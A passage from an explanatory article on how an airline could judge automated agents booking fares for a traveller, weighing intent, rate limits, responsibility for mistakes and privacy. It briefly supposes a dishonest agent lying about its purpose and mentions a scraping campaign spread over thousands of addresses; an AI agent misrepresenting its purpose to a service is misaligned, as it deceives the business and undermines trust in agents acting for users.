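Intent is much harder to judge. A request for Friday's fares looks the same whether it comes from Ana's assistant, a price scraper or a rival airline. The airline could ask agents to state their purpose, but a dishonest one would lie, and the IETF group has excluded a vocabulary for bots' intentions from its work. A pattern of requests reveals more than a single request, but the airline can see a pattern only if it knows which requests belong together.

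The same difficulty weakens limits. A rule of ten searches per visitor does little if the airline can't tell visitors apart. A cap on each address would have stopped very little of the campaign HUMAN Security described, which used thousands of addresses. Any cap therefore needs a way to recognise returning visitors, though an anonymous credential would be enough.

Limits also don't determine who is responsible when something goes wrong within them. If an agent books the wrong flight for less than the maximum, somebody still has to find out who should pay.

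Judging intent can also expose more private information than checking identity. To decide whether a purchase matches what Ana wanted, the airline needs to know her wishes, and her instructions may mention the interview or the medical condition that she would rather keep from the airline. If the airline checks only a signature, it learns only that she used a certain company's assistant.
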